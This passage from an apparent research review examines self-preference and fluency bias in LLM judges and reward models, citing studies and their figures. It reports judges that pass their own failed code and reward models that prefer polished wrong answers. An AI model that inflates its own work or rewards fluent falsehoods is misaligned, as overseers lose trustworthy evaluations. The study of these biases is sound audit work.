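The same judges did badly when their own answer was the wrong one. Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in maths and 73% on general knowledge. In both areas, stronger models tended to make this mistake more often than weaker ones.

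These results are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong when their rival is right. Suppose, using two invented figures, that Qwen's answer is the correct one in 960 of 1,000 pairs and that Qwen picks it in 98% of those, which makes 941 deserved choices. If Qwen also picks its own answer in 86% of the other 40 pairs, it makes 34 undeserved choices, and 96.5% of its choices of itself are deserved. An auditor who looks only at overall accuracy would hardly notice those 34 errors. They matter more to someone using the judge to find Qwen's mistakes, because it would miss 34 of the 40.

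But even 86% does not establish self-preference. If Qwen gave a wrong answer because it misunderstood the problem, it might also choose the same wrong answer from another model.

### A baseline for judge error

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge then compared the replacement with the same rival answer as before. Self-preference is the difference between the two results:

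self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so an answer counts as "wrong" if other models judged it worse than its rival. The table gives some of the results. The third column can be calculated from the second and fourth.

| Judge and task | Picks its own wrong answer | Picks another model's | Difference (points) | Cases |
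|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 27B, maths | 42.7% | 41.3% | +1.4 | 99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, maths | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 | 144 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

In maths, most judges were no more likely to choose their own wrong answer than another model's. The evidence for self-preference was stronger on general knowledge, especially among larger models. The last row directly challenges the finding of Panickssery and colleagues, since it uses GPT-4 and one of their two collections of news articles. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior summaries. However, this result depends on GPT-5.2's judgment of which summaries were inferior.

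Across 37,448 queries, 51% of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. The other 49% are not all false alarms. Strong judges make few mistakes, so there are few cases to test. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, had a difference of 9.4 points in maths but narrowly missed significance (p = .051) with only 29 cases.

Roytburg and colleagues also conclude that judge error accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. This figure is easy to misread because their starting figure is the rate at which judges pick their own wrong answers, which would be above zero for any judge that makes mistakes. In the table, the baseline removes 63% of Qwen2.5-72B's starting figure, yet Qwen still chose its own wrong answers 1.6 times as often as other models'. If the baseline removed 89.6%, a judge would still choose its own about 1.12 times as often. The lay summary on the *Are LLM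 Evaluators Really Narcissists?* conference page gives 89.6% as the share of reported cases with no self-preference, which is hard to reconcile with 51% remaining significant.

The baseline also changes which judges look worst. On a set of general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest raw rate of choosing its own inferior answers, at 49%. Subtracting the baseline left a self-preference of 3.2 points, the second lowest. An auditor who chose a judge by the raw rates might have rejected one of the better ones.

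### Ratios for twelve judges

Developers increasingly give judges a list of yes-or-no criteria, called a rubric, instead of asking which answer is better. Pombal and colleagues studied self-preference in this format. They started with the judge's false positive rate, which here is the share of failed criteria that the judge wrongly marks as met. They then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for models from other families:

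overestimation ratio = false positive rate on its own answers ÷ average false positive rate on unrelated models' answers

On code, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs had failed, or 38.0%, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models. The ratio of these rates is about 20, whereas a judge that is equally lenient with everyone has a ratio of 1.

The table gives the ratios for three tasks: following instructions that a program can check (such as using no commas), writing code, and answering medical questions. The last two columns give the false positive rates behind the ratios for code.

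| Judge | Instructions | Code | Medical | Own failed code tests passed | Others' failed code tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 | 13.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 52.3% | 50.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.80 | 79.2% | 67.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 | 77.8% | 57.9% |
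| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21 | 0.96 | 28.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 30.4% | 28.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 | 6.3% | 7.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 | 19.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 | 38.0% | 1.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 | 38.0% | 22.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 | 29.7% | 16.6% |

On code, eight of the twelve judges had a ratio with a 95% interval entirely above 1. On medical answers, six had intervals above 1 and four had intervals below, so some judges judged their own answers more harshly than others'. On instruction following, most intervals included 1. GPT-5 failed only 32 of those instructions, and its interval ran from 0.48 to 2.53.

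The ratio needs to be read alongside the false positive rates, because Llama 4 Maverick's ratio on code is only 1.34, yet the model passed 78% of its own failures, twice GPT-5's rate. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. An auditor could reasonably use it to check other models' code, but not its own.

The interval for GPT-5's ratio on code, 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow because Pombal and colleagues calculated it by resampling individual tests. GPT-5's verdicts on tests of the same program are unlikely to be independent, and with an average of about 32 tests per problem, a few faulty programs could account for many of its 337 failures.

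GPT-5's mistakes may also be harder to spot than other models'. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one model at a time, using only tests that both models had failed. The ratio was 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B, 5.5 against Claude Sonnet and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. All three intervals are wide but lie above 3. The difficulty of spotting mistakes therefore seems to explain only part of the original ratio.

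The results for a panel of judges support this. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among GPT-5 and the largest judge from each of four other families. The panel still marked tests that GPT-5 had failed as passed 4.2 times as often as tests that unrelated models had failed. Since GPT-5 had one vote in five, at least two other judges must have made each of these errors. On instructions, the panel did not reduce any member's ratio by a statistically significant amount.

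On medical questions, the correct verdict is itself a majority vote among five judges, so those ratios are less certain. Still, relative to how it scored other models, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. An excess of that size could change the order of models on a leaderboard.

Self-preference also depends on the format of the judging task. Pombal and colleagues had the open-weight judges evaluate the same answers to instructions in several formats. Self-preference was clearly worst when judges compared two answers directly. It was about the same when they used a rubric as when they gave one overall score. A judge may identify its own answer more easily when a rival's is beside it. An auditor should therefore not expect a ratio measured with rubrics to hold for pairwise comparisons.

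### A shared taste for model-written text

These measures all compare how a judge treats its own answers with how it treats other models' answers. If judges overrate every model's writing equally, the bias cancels out and the ratio is 1. Researchers need human-written text to detect this bias.

Laurito and colleagues published such a test in *PNAS* in 2025. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write descriptions of the same items. Each model then chose between a human description and a model's, seeing each pair in both orders. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, depending on which model was choosing, while people chose them 36% of the time.

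This large difference in taste is not necessarily an error, since both descriptions were of the same product and both could be true. Still, an auditor who uses a model judge to compare human and machine writing should expect it to favour the machine writing more than people would.

In October 2026, Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to find out whether each model also had an extra preference for its own descriptions. The same five models had written and chosen, so the results form a five-by-five table for each kind of item. Żatuchin modelled the share of choices that went to writer i when model j was choosing as

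share = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ × (1 if i = j, otherwise 0) + error

Here μ is the overall level, aᵢ is how much all the models favor writer i's text, and bⱼ is how much model j favors model-written text in general. The own-model premium, γ, is the extra share a model gives to its own text. In a complete table, γ equals the average of the five own-model cells minus the average of the other 20. For products, that is 0.788 − 0.775 = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

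The premium across all three kinds of item was +0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. To test whether chance could explain it, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as each writer's "own" model in all 120 possible ways. The premium was at least as large in 17 of them (p = 0.14). The test would have had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 0.05, so a large one is unlikely, but it could easily have missed a premium of 0.02 or 0.03. The evidence for a premium was strongest for films, at +0.054 (p = 0.07).

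Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question affects the company's business. If models all prefer the same kind of description, a company can write one for all of them. The counts are public, so others can check the calculation. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, which is a more serious limitation for anyone choosing a judge now.

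Żatuchin applied the same method to a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one written by a model. The premium was much larger there, at +0.148 (p = 0.042). But a model's own passage is likely to repeat claims the model would make anyway, so choosing it may reflect agreement with the content more than a preference for the style. Models also showed about the same premium for passages written by other models in their family.

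According to Żatuchin, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured themselves and nine were biased against themselves. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found no self-preference in four models when a program decided which answers were valid, but the test could not rule out effects smaller than 13 percentage points.

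### Judge error and repeated mistakes

Judge error explains much of the raw preference, but it can also produce a bias that the usual baseline doesn't remove. A model that misreads a programming problem while writing code may misread it the same way while judging. It will then pass its own faulty program and reject one with a different fault. This would look like self-preference even if the judge ignored style and authorship.

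Roytburg and colleagues partly tested for this by using only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge's. Their results were similar, though less precise, so repeated mistakes are probably not the whole explanation. Repeated mistakes are harder to rule out as an explanation for GPT-5's code, because Pombal and colleagues matched programs on the tests they failed, and two programs can fail the same test for different reasons.

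Results are mixed on whether more reasoning reduces self-preference, as it should if careless judging is the cause. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their baseline and found that the benefit was inconsistent and some Qwen models became more biased. When Pombal and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on the instructions task, accuracy improved slightly but the overestimation ratio did not fall.

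### Predictability and shared style

Predictability can't explain all of the remaining bias either, at least on code. Pombal and colleagues found a ratio of 1.48 on code even among the texts most predictable to each judge. Their data provide little evidence about less predictable texts, because those seldom included judges' own answers. Length may be part of the explanation. Across all twelve judges, the ratio on code rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of their own answers to 5.32 for the longest, perhaps because long programs are harder to check.

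A style shared by related models fits some results better than a judge's preference for its own work. GPT-oss-120B was even more lenient with GPT-5's failed code (a ratio of 8.95) than with its own (5.97). A judge that favoured code it recognised as its own would probably not do this. A shared style would explain the result, but so would a shared tendency to make the same mistakes.

Style and predictability are difficult to separate because models trained on similar text tend to write text that they can all predict well. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues found that self-preference fell when they trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same conversations. The shared training could have given the two models a common style, made each one's writing more predictable to the other, or both.

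### Recognition and labels

The best recent evidence for self-recognition is a further check by Pombal and colleagues, who asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer. The overestimation ratio was 1.88 when a judge correctly identified its own code and 0.72 when it did not. The difference was smaller for medical answers (1.01 and 0.78). Recognition may have caused the leniency, but some judges may tend to say yes to both "did you write this?" and "does this pass?". Code that looks good could also prompt a yes to both questions.

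Chae and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment with their sets of story ideas. For each of the ten judges, they paired sets that the judge had already rated almost equally, one chosen by the judge itself and one by another model. They then showed the judge each set twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 on a 7-point scale compared with the "other" label. The real author made almost no difference (0.02). All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with its scores without labels, Claude Opus 4.7 raised scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered scores for work labelled as another model's. Most of the others did both.

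In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered the feasibility score.

These experiments show that information about authorship can bias a judge, but not that judges work out authorship for themselves. Chae and colleagues found no self-preference without labels (+0.003 points, excluding two judges whose scores barely varied). They take this as evidence against the predictability explanation, because each model's recognisable pattern of choices should have been familiar to it. But they did not measure how predictable the choices were to the judges, and all the choices came from the same fixed sentences, so the result can't rule out a preference for familiar wording.

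An auditor should remove authorship labels from the judge's prompt. This step is easy to overlook when a model reviews its own draft, since the prompt often labels the draft as the model's own.

To find the cause of the rest of the bias, an auditor could separate who made a mistake from who worded it. The judge and a second model would each supply wrong answers, and both would then rewrite all of them without changing the claims. If the judge passes its own mistakes more often, whichever model worded them, the likely cause is that it repeats the same error when grading. If it passes answers in its own wording more often, whichever model made the mistake, the cause is style, predictability or recognition. Measuring the perplexity of each version, and asking the judge in a separate session who wrote it, would help distinguish these three.

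## Testing whether fluent false answers beat plain true ones

Raters who prefer fluent text also consider whether an answer is true, and that may affect their choice more than polish does. The audits described so far mostly try to hold correctness fixed, which is the right way to detect the preference but doesn't show whether it is strong enough to make raters choose a false answer over a true one. Testing that requires having raters choose between a true answer and a false one while varying the polish of each.

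### The four-version test

For each question, the tester writes a true answer and a false one that differs from it in a single claim. An editor then polishes both without changing what they claim, which gives four versions. Raters see one true and one false version at a time, in random order, and the tester counts how often they choose the false one. The table shows invented results for 100 comparisons for each true-false pairing.

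| True answer | False answer | False answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 12 |
| Plain | Polished | 31 |
| Polished | Plain | 4 |
| Polished | Polished | 12 |

When only the false answer is polished, it wins 31 times out of 100 instead of 12, so fluency adds 19 points. The plain true answer still wins the other 69. An auditor should report both the 19-point increase and the 69 wins, to show that these raters usually choose the true answer but accept more than twice as many errors when the false one is polished. With samples this small, the margin of error on the increase is about 11 points, so a real test would need several hundred questions.

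A formula like the one for the human audit separates the two influences:

P(false answer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(τ − κ × (polish_false − polish_true)))

Polish is 1 for a polished answer and 0 for a plain one, τ measures how strongly raters favour truth, and κ measures how strongly they favour polish. The first row of the table gives τ = ln(88/12) = 1.99. The second gives τ − κ = ln(69/31) = 0.80, so κ is 1.19. A polished falsehood beats a plain truth more than half the time only if κ is larger than τ.

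The last two rows of the table are calculated from the formula, but a real test would measure them and so check the formula. Polish might make errors harder to notice in any answer. Raters would then choose the false answer more often when both answers are polished than when both are plain, and the formula would be wrong.

The same preference for polish causes far more errors when raters can't tell which answer is true. If τ is 0 and κ is still 1.19, the polished false answer wins 77% of the time. Results on easy questions are therefore a poor guide to results on hard ones, and the tester should report the two separately.

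The damage also depends on how often the false answer is the more polished one. Suppose that half of all pairs differ in polish. If the false answer is the more polished one in half of those pairs, false answers win about 15% of all comparisons, slightly more than the 12% they would win if no pairs differed in polish. If the false answer is always the more polished one in those pairs, false answers win about 22%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) scored real legal answers separately for relevance to the question and correctness, and found a correlation of only 0.08 between the two across answers. Relevance is not the same as polish, but if polish is also nearly unrelated to correctness, false legal answers are about as likely as true ones to be the more polished. Training on ratings could change that by making wrong answers more convincing.

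### Style against substance in reward models

The nearest published equivalent is *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which tests reward models. The researchers had GPT-4o produce a right and a wrong answer to each prompt, then made three versions of each answer: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three of these, the right answer has the richer style in three, and the wrong answer has it in the other three.

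Some of the errors are small. One right answer states that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong one says "entanglement" instead. A reward model gave the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer that ended with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

Two later papers report results on the same test. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had checked. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a Gemma 2 model on an older public dataset as a baseline for its own experiments. The table converts the published accuracies into error rates to show how often the wrong answer won.

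| Reward model | Right answer has richer style | Same style | Wrong answer has richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 11.0% | 25.3% | 53.4% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 42.5% | 32.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, older data (2026) | 12.4% | 29.4% | 57.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 3 0.6B (2025) | 9.7% | 22.0% | 45.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B (2025) | 3.0% | 5.0% | 13.5% |
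| The same with 40 million pairs (2025) | 2.4% | 3.1% | 6.5% |

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The 2024 Skywork model had the best average score, but when the wrong answer had the richer style, it chose that answer slightly more than half the time overall and about 70% of the time in maths and code. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did better when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one.

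By 2025 this was no longer true of the best models. Skywork's 2024 model and its two 8-billion-parameter models from 2025 all started from Llama 3.1, so the improvement must have come mainly from training. Size matters too, since the smallest new model was only a little better than the old one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that the 26-million-pair Llama model led another benchmark, RewardBench 2, at the time of its experiments. But the Gemma result shows that training on the older data can still produce a reward model that prefers an elaborate wrong answer to a plain right one.

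A reward model could also do well in one column of the table by learning to prefer a particular style. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 model judges compared pairs of answers on qualities such as clarity and detail. By changing only how much each quality counted, the researchers brought several judges into near-perfect agreement with the correct answers in their RM-Bench pairs. They attribute this to the clear differences in style between right and wrong answers. A model that had learned to pick the plainer answer would do well in the last column and badly in the first. The new 8-billion-parameter models do well in both columns, and also when the styles match, so a preference for plainer answers can't explain their scores.

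RM-Bench is an imperfect test of fluency. Its richer styles are longer and more heavily formatted, which need not make them easier to read or more predictable. In the chat questions, the concise right answers average 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones about 400. Answers that short leave things out, and a reward model may reasonably give a higher score for including some of them. A quarter of the overall score comes from safety prompts, where the "wrong" answer is harmful or needlessly refuses to help, and may contain nothing false. The chat questions are closest to the four-version test, but there are only 129 of them.

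### Judges that miss factual errors

Early studies of model judges found the same weakness. Yen-Shan Chen, Jing Jin and colleagues (2024) cite two of them in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. Wu and Aji (2023) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Guiming Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers could exploit the biases of model judges.

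Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, measured how much different faults lower a model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. They changed one model's answers in several ways. They introduced the factual errors themselves, for example by changing "always" to "never", and had GPT-4o-mini make the other changes, with instructions to keep every factual claim. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge.

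| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

These figures suggest that the judge penalizes rudeness far more than error, but they don't show that it would prefer a false answer to the true version of that answer, because it compared each altered answer with GPT-4's answer, not with the original. The factual change also affects only one claim, whereas the sarcasm runs through the whole answer. A fairer comparison would need several sizes of error and several degrees of sarcasm.

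Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges for separate verdicts on style, correctness and other qualities. Across the models tested, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. Style may have determined the overall verdict, but each judge gave all its verdicts on a pair together, so an overall preference for one answer could equally have raised its style score. Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect of one judgment on another in people, who marked irrelevant answers as less factual.

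Tests that plant errors in fluent text show more directly whether judges notice them. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 test by Doddapaneni and colleagues in which judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases on average. In the paper's own test, a language model wrote four increasingly false but still fluent versions of each of 100 correct answers. In one series, the date of the Declaration of Independence moves to August and then to 1781, and in the last version the colonies are leaving Spanish rule.

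Six open-weight judges scored the answers with a correct answer to consult. The Kendall correlations between their scores and the amount of error ran from −0.70 to −0.86, where −1 would mean perfect ranking. Ignoring ties, a judge at −0.86 put about 93% of pairs in the right order. Methods that split an answer into claims and checked each one reached −0.94 to −0.96. The judges did fairly well, but judges in normal use often have no correct answer to consult, and many of the comparisons involved answers with several errors. The experiments date from 2025, and none of the judges was a leading model.

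Stronger judges are better at finding the right answer when both are fluent. JudgeBench, which Gharsallah and colleagues also describe, uses difficult questions and pairs of answers of which only one is correct. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that GPT-4o chose correctly in 50.6% of the knowledge pairs, no better than chance. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest setting, scored 67.5% on knowledge, 87.5% on maths and 100% on coding. Reasoning can lead a judge to a maths answer but can't supply a fact it never learned. In the terms of the four-version test, o3-mini's τ was high for code and low for obscure facts, so polish could affect its choices more on facts. Judges released since early 2025 probably know more, though the gap between subjects may remain.

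A judge can fail by not noticing an error or by noticing it and choosing the answer anyway. Cao and colleagues asked their 21 judges to compare answers overall and on 87 qualities. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on individual qualities 85.9% of the time on average. They agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance, so at least one of them was often wrong about the facts. Even when two judges agreed on every quality that both had clearly judged (at least 20 qualities in each case), they chose different winners 14.5% of the time, so they must have weighed the qualities differently. Gemma 3 27B's choices, for example, depended more on empathy than on correctness.

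Recent model judges still favor some styles of answer, although stronger judges are less susceptible to some forms of this bias. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of bias towards answers with meaningless padding fell from 0.547 for a small Qwen 3 model to about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. *Judging the Judges* reports that four of five judges chose the markdown version of an answer over plain prose in 73% to 97% of pairs, compared with 57% for its two human annotators. Neither result shows how often a current judge would choose a well-formatted false answer over a plain true one.

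There is less evidence on people. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers overlooked most errors in assertive answers, but they had no plain true version to choose instead. Expert readers may do much better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), experienced members of Poland's public procurement appeals board marked judgments that language models had written for the board's entrance exam. The longest, by Claude 4 Sonnet, ran to over 3,500 words and cited provisions that don't exist. The examiners said, "It looks legitimate until you read it carefully". A model that graded the same work gave substantially different marks. The exercise was small, and few paid raters have the examiners' expertise or time.

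### When truth wins

The best contrary evidence comes from Yen-Shan Chen and colleagues, in a paper published in the *Findings* of the 2025 ACL conference. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question from documents found by a search. If models trusted fluent text too much, their own false statements could displace true human-written ones as machine-written pages spread across the web.

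The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of two collections of real search queries, each with a human-written passage that answered it. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rewrote the passages, and the researchers made false versions by swapping in a wrong answer. The rewrites were more predictable than the human passages. In the Natural Questions collection, for example, average perplexity was 36.1 for the human passages and 19.4 for Llama 2's. Each model then read one true and one false passage and answered the question, and its answer showed which passage it had followed.

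| Model and questions | Followed true human passage over its own false one | Followed its own true passage over false human one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | 68.7% | 69.3% |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 81.4% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2, MS MARCO | 67.3% | 68.0% |

These columns correspond to the two middle rows of the four-version test. The false passage is more fluent in the first column, and the true passage is more fluent in the second. If fluency mattered, the second column should be clearly higher, but the two always differ by less than one percentage point. A preference as strong as the one in the HelpSteer ratings would have separated them by roughly 11 points for Llama 2 on Natural Questions. The model rewrote the passages itself, so the result is also evidence against self-preference in this task.

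The same models behaved differently as judges. When they rated the quality of single passages from 1 to 5, both gave their own false passages slightly higher marks than the true human ones, by 0.06 to 0.31 points. When they rated how suitable each passage was for answering the question, GPT-3.5 favoured the true human passages by 0.27 and 0.40 points on the two collections. Llama 2 still preferred its own false passages on Natural Questions, by 0.41, and was neutral on the other collection. A judge asked only about "quality" may be right to give well-written text more credit. The instruction can change whether the same model prefers a fluent false passage or a true one, even when the text is the same.

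The false passages may have been unusually easy to reject. Even on questions the models had got wrong five times out of five without help, they followed the true passage 57% to 75% of the time. They apparently didn't know the answers, so something in the passages must have helped them. The help probably came from the rest of each false passage, which still fitted the true answer because the researchers had changed only the answer. If a passage describes a composer's life in Vienna and then names an English painter, a careful reader will notice the mismatch. A false answer that a model writes from scratch is likely to be more consistent.

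One exception came when GPT-3.5 wrote passages directly from a question and its correct answer. It then preferred them to the human passages 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO. Llama 2's preferences were closer to neutral. Both passages in each comparison were true, so the result shows a preference for text written to fit the question, but not whether that preference would hold if the text were false and the alternative true. The test also used only 100 passages, and both models are several generations old.

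### Repetition effects in language models

Researchers can also test repetition in language models, because a prompt can contain the same claim several times. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) gave the standard illusory truth experiment to 1,000 people and to GPT-3, which simulated 1,000 participants. Each participant rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or cheerfulness, and then rated a second set of 32, half of which they had already seen.

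To compare the ratings with and without earlier exposure, they fitted a line:

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is a statement's average rating when it is new, r′ is its average rating after exposure, and 3.5 is the middle of the six-point scale. The offset is the rise for a statement that starts at 3.5. It was 0.26 for people and 0.54 for GPT-3, although GPT-3's interval, from 0.22 to 0.95, includes the human figure. The tilt was negative for both, so statements with lower initial ratings gained more. By this formula, exposure raises a GPT-3 rating of 2 by 0.81 points and a rating of 5 by 0.27.

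For both GPT-3 and people, seeing a statement before raised only its truth rating, and it had no effect on that rating if they had already rated the statement's truth the first time.

The match is less impressive than it looks because GPT-3 had no memory of the first round. The researchers had to list each earlier statement in the second prompt, along with the rating GPT-3 had given it. If that rating was for truth, GPT-3 could copy it, which would explain why exposure had no further effect. If it was for interest, the prompt still presented the statement as worth rating, which might lead a model trained on ordinary text to rate it as more likely to be true.

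The effect also varies between models. In September 2026, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák tested four models that played social media users (*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*). Each model read five short news feeds in turn and could comment on or share the posts. One statement appeared in all five feeds. The model then rated that statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher the repeated statements scored than the new ones.

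| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect because its truth ratings rose most. They classify Qwen's result as mere exposure, a general liking for familiar things, because its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings. The distinction is useful, but Gemma is a weak example of it because its sentiment ratings also rose, by 0.70, while only truth ratings rose in Griffin and colleagues' human data. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change reliably. All four models are small, so we can't predict from this study how the strongest judges would behave.

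Even a clear rise in truth ratings may not come from fluency. Repetition makes text more predictable to a language model, which usually assigns a sentence a much higher probability when the same sentence appears earlier in the prompt. But this should also be true of GPT-5-nano, whose truth ratings did not change, so greater predictability is probably not enough by itself to raise them. Repetition could also raise ratings in ways that don't involve fluency. In Bouleimen and colleagues' experiment, a model that had shared a post several times could see its earlier replies, and might have rated the post as true to be consistent with them.

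A model may also treat each repetition as another piece of evidence. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. They put the facts in tables so that writing style could not affect the choice. The models generally favoured government and newspaper sources over individuals and social media users, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this. The repeated claim would have been more predictable, so the experiment doesn't rule out fluency as the cause. But it also looks as if the models counted each repetition as further support, which is sensible when the sources are independent.

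To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could repeat a statement's exact words without anyone endorsing them, for example in a spelling exercise or a sentence that calls the statement false. Either would make the words more predictable, so a rise in truth ratings would support a fluency-like effect. If ratings rose only when someone asserted the statement, and rose more with five independent sources than with one source quoted five times, the model would be treating repetition as evidence. The experimenter should also clear the model's own replies from the prompt and record the statement's surprise score just before each rating.

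When a judge reads five answers at once and four come from the same model and share a wrong date, it may treat the four as independent sources. An auditor can test for this by showing the judge one true and one false answer, then adding either exact or reworded copies of the false one and counting how often the verdict changes. If reworded copies change the verdict as often as exact ones, familiar wording is unlikely to be the main cause.

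## What training does with a preference for fluent text

The HelpSteer raters had a mild preference for predictable text, about 59% to 41% for a difference of one standard deviation in predictability. Training can magnify this preference because developers adjust a model towards whatever scores highest, and a small advantage in score can lead the model to give one of two answers nearly every time. Whether the model then states more falsehoods depends on how the reward for fluent text compares with the reward for correct answers, and on whether the raters could tell which answers were correct.

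### How a preference sharpens the model

In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from the one they started with. For each prompt, training looks for the policy π (the probability the model gives to every possible answer) that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π_ref is the starting model, such as a base model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) over the trained model's answers y, and it is zero when the two models are identical. β is the penalty per unit of divergence, so a small β lets training move the model further from π_ref to increase reward.

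Written out over all possible answers, the objective is

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. That is only true if the expression in square brackets has the same value, c, for every answer. Rearranging gives

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + (r(y) − c) ÷ β

so π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β).

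Zhang and colleagues put their model of a rater's reward, r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) plus noise, into this standard result. The noise drops out along with c. The α term contributes exp((α ÷ β) × log π_ref(y)), which is π_ref(y) raised to the power α ÷ β. Combining it with the π_ref(y) already in the formula gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) ÷ β), with γ = 1 + α ÷ β

If α is 0, then γ is 1 and training changes the base model's odds only according to how good the answers are. If α and β are both 0.1, then γ is 2, and an answer that was three times as likely as another equally good answer becomes nine times as likely as that answer.

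Zhang and colleagues use this sharpening to explain why chat models give repetitive answers. In one of their tests, 95% of replies to a request to name a US state were "California".

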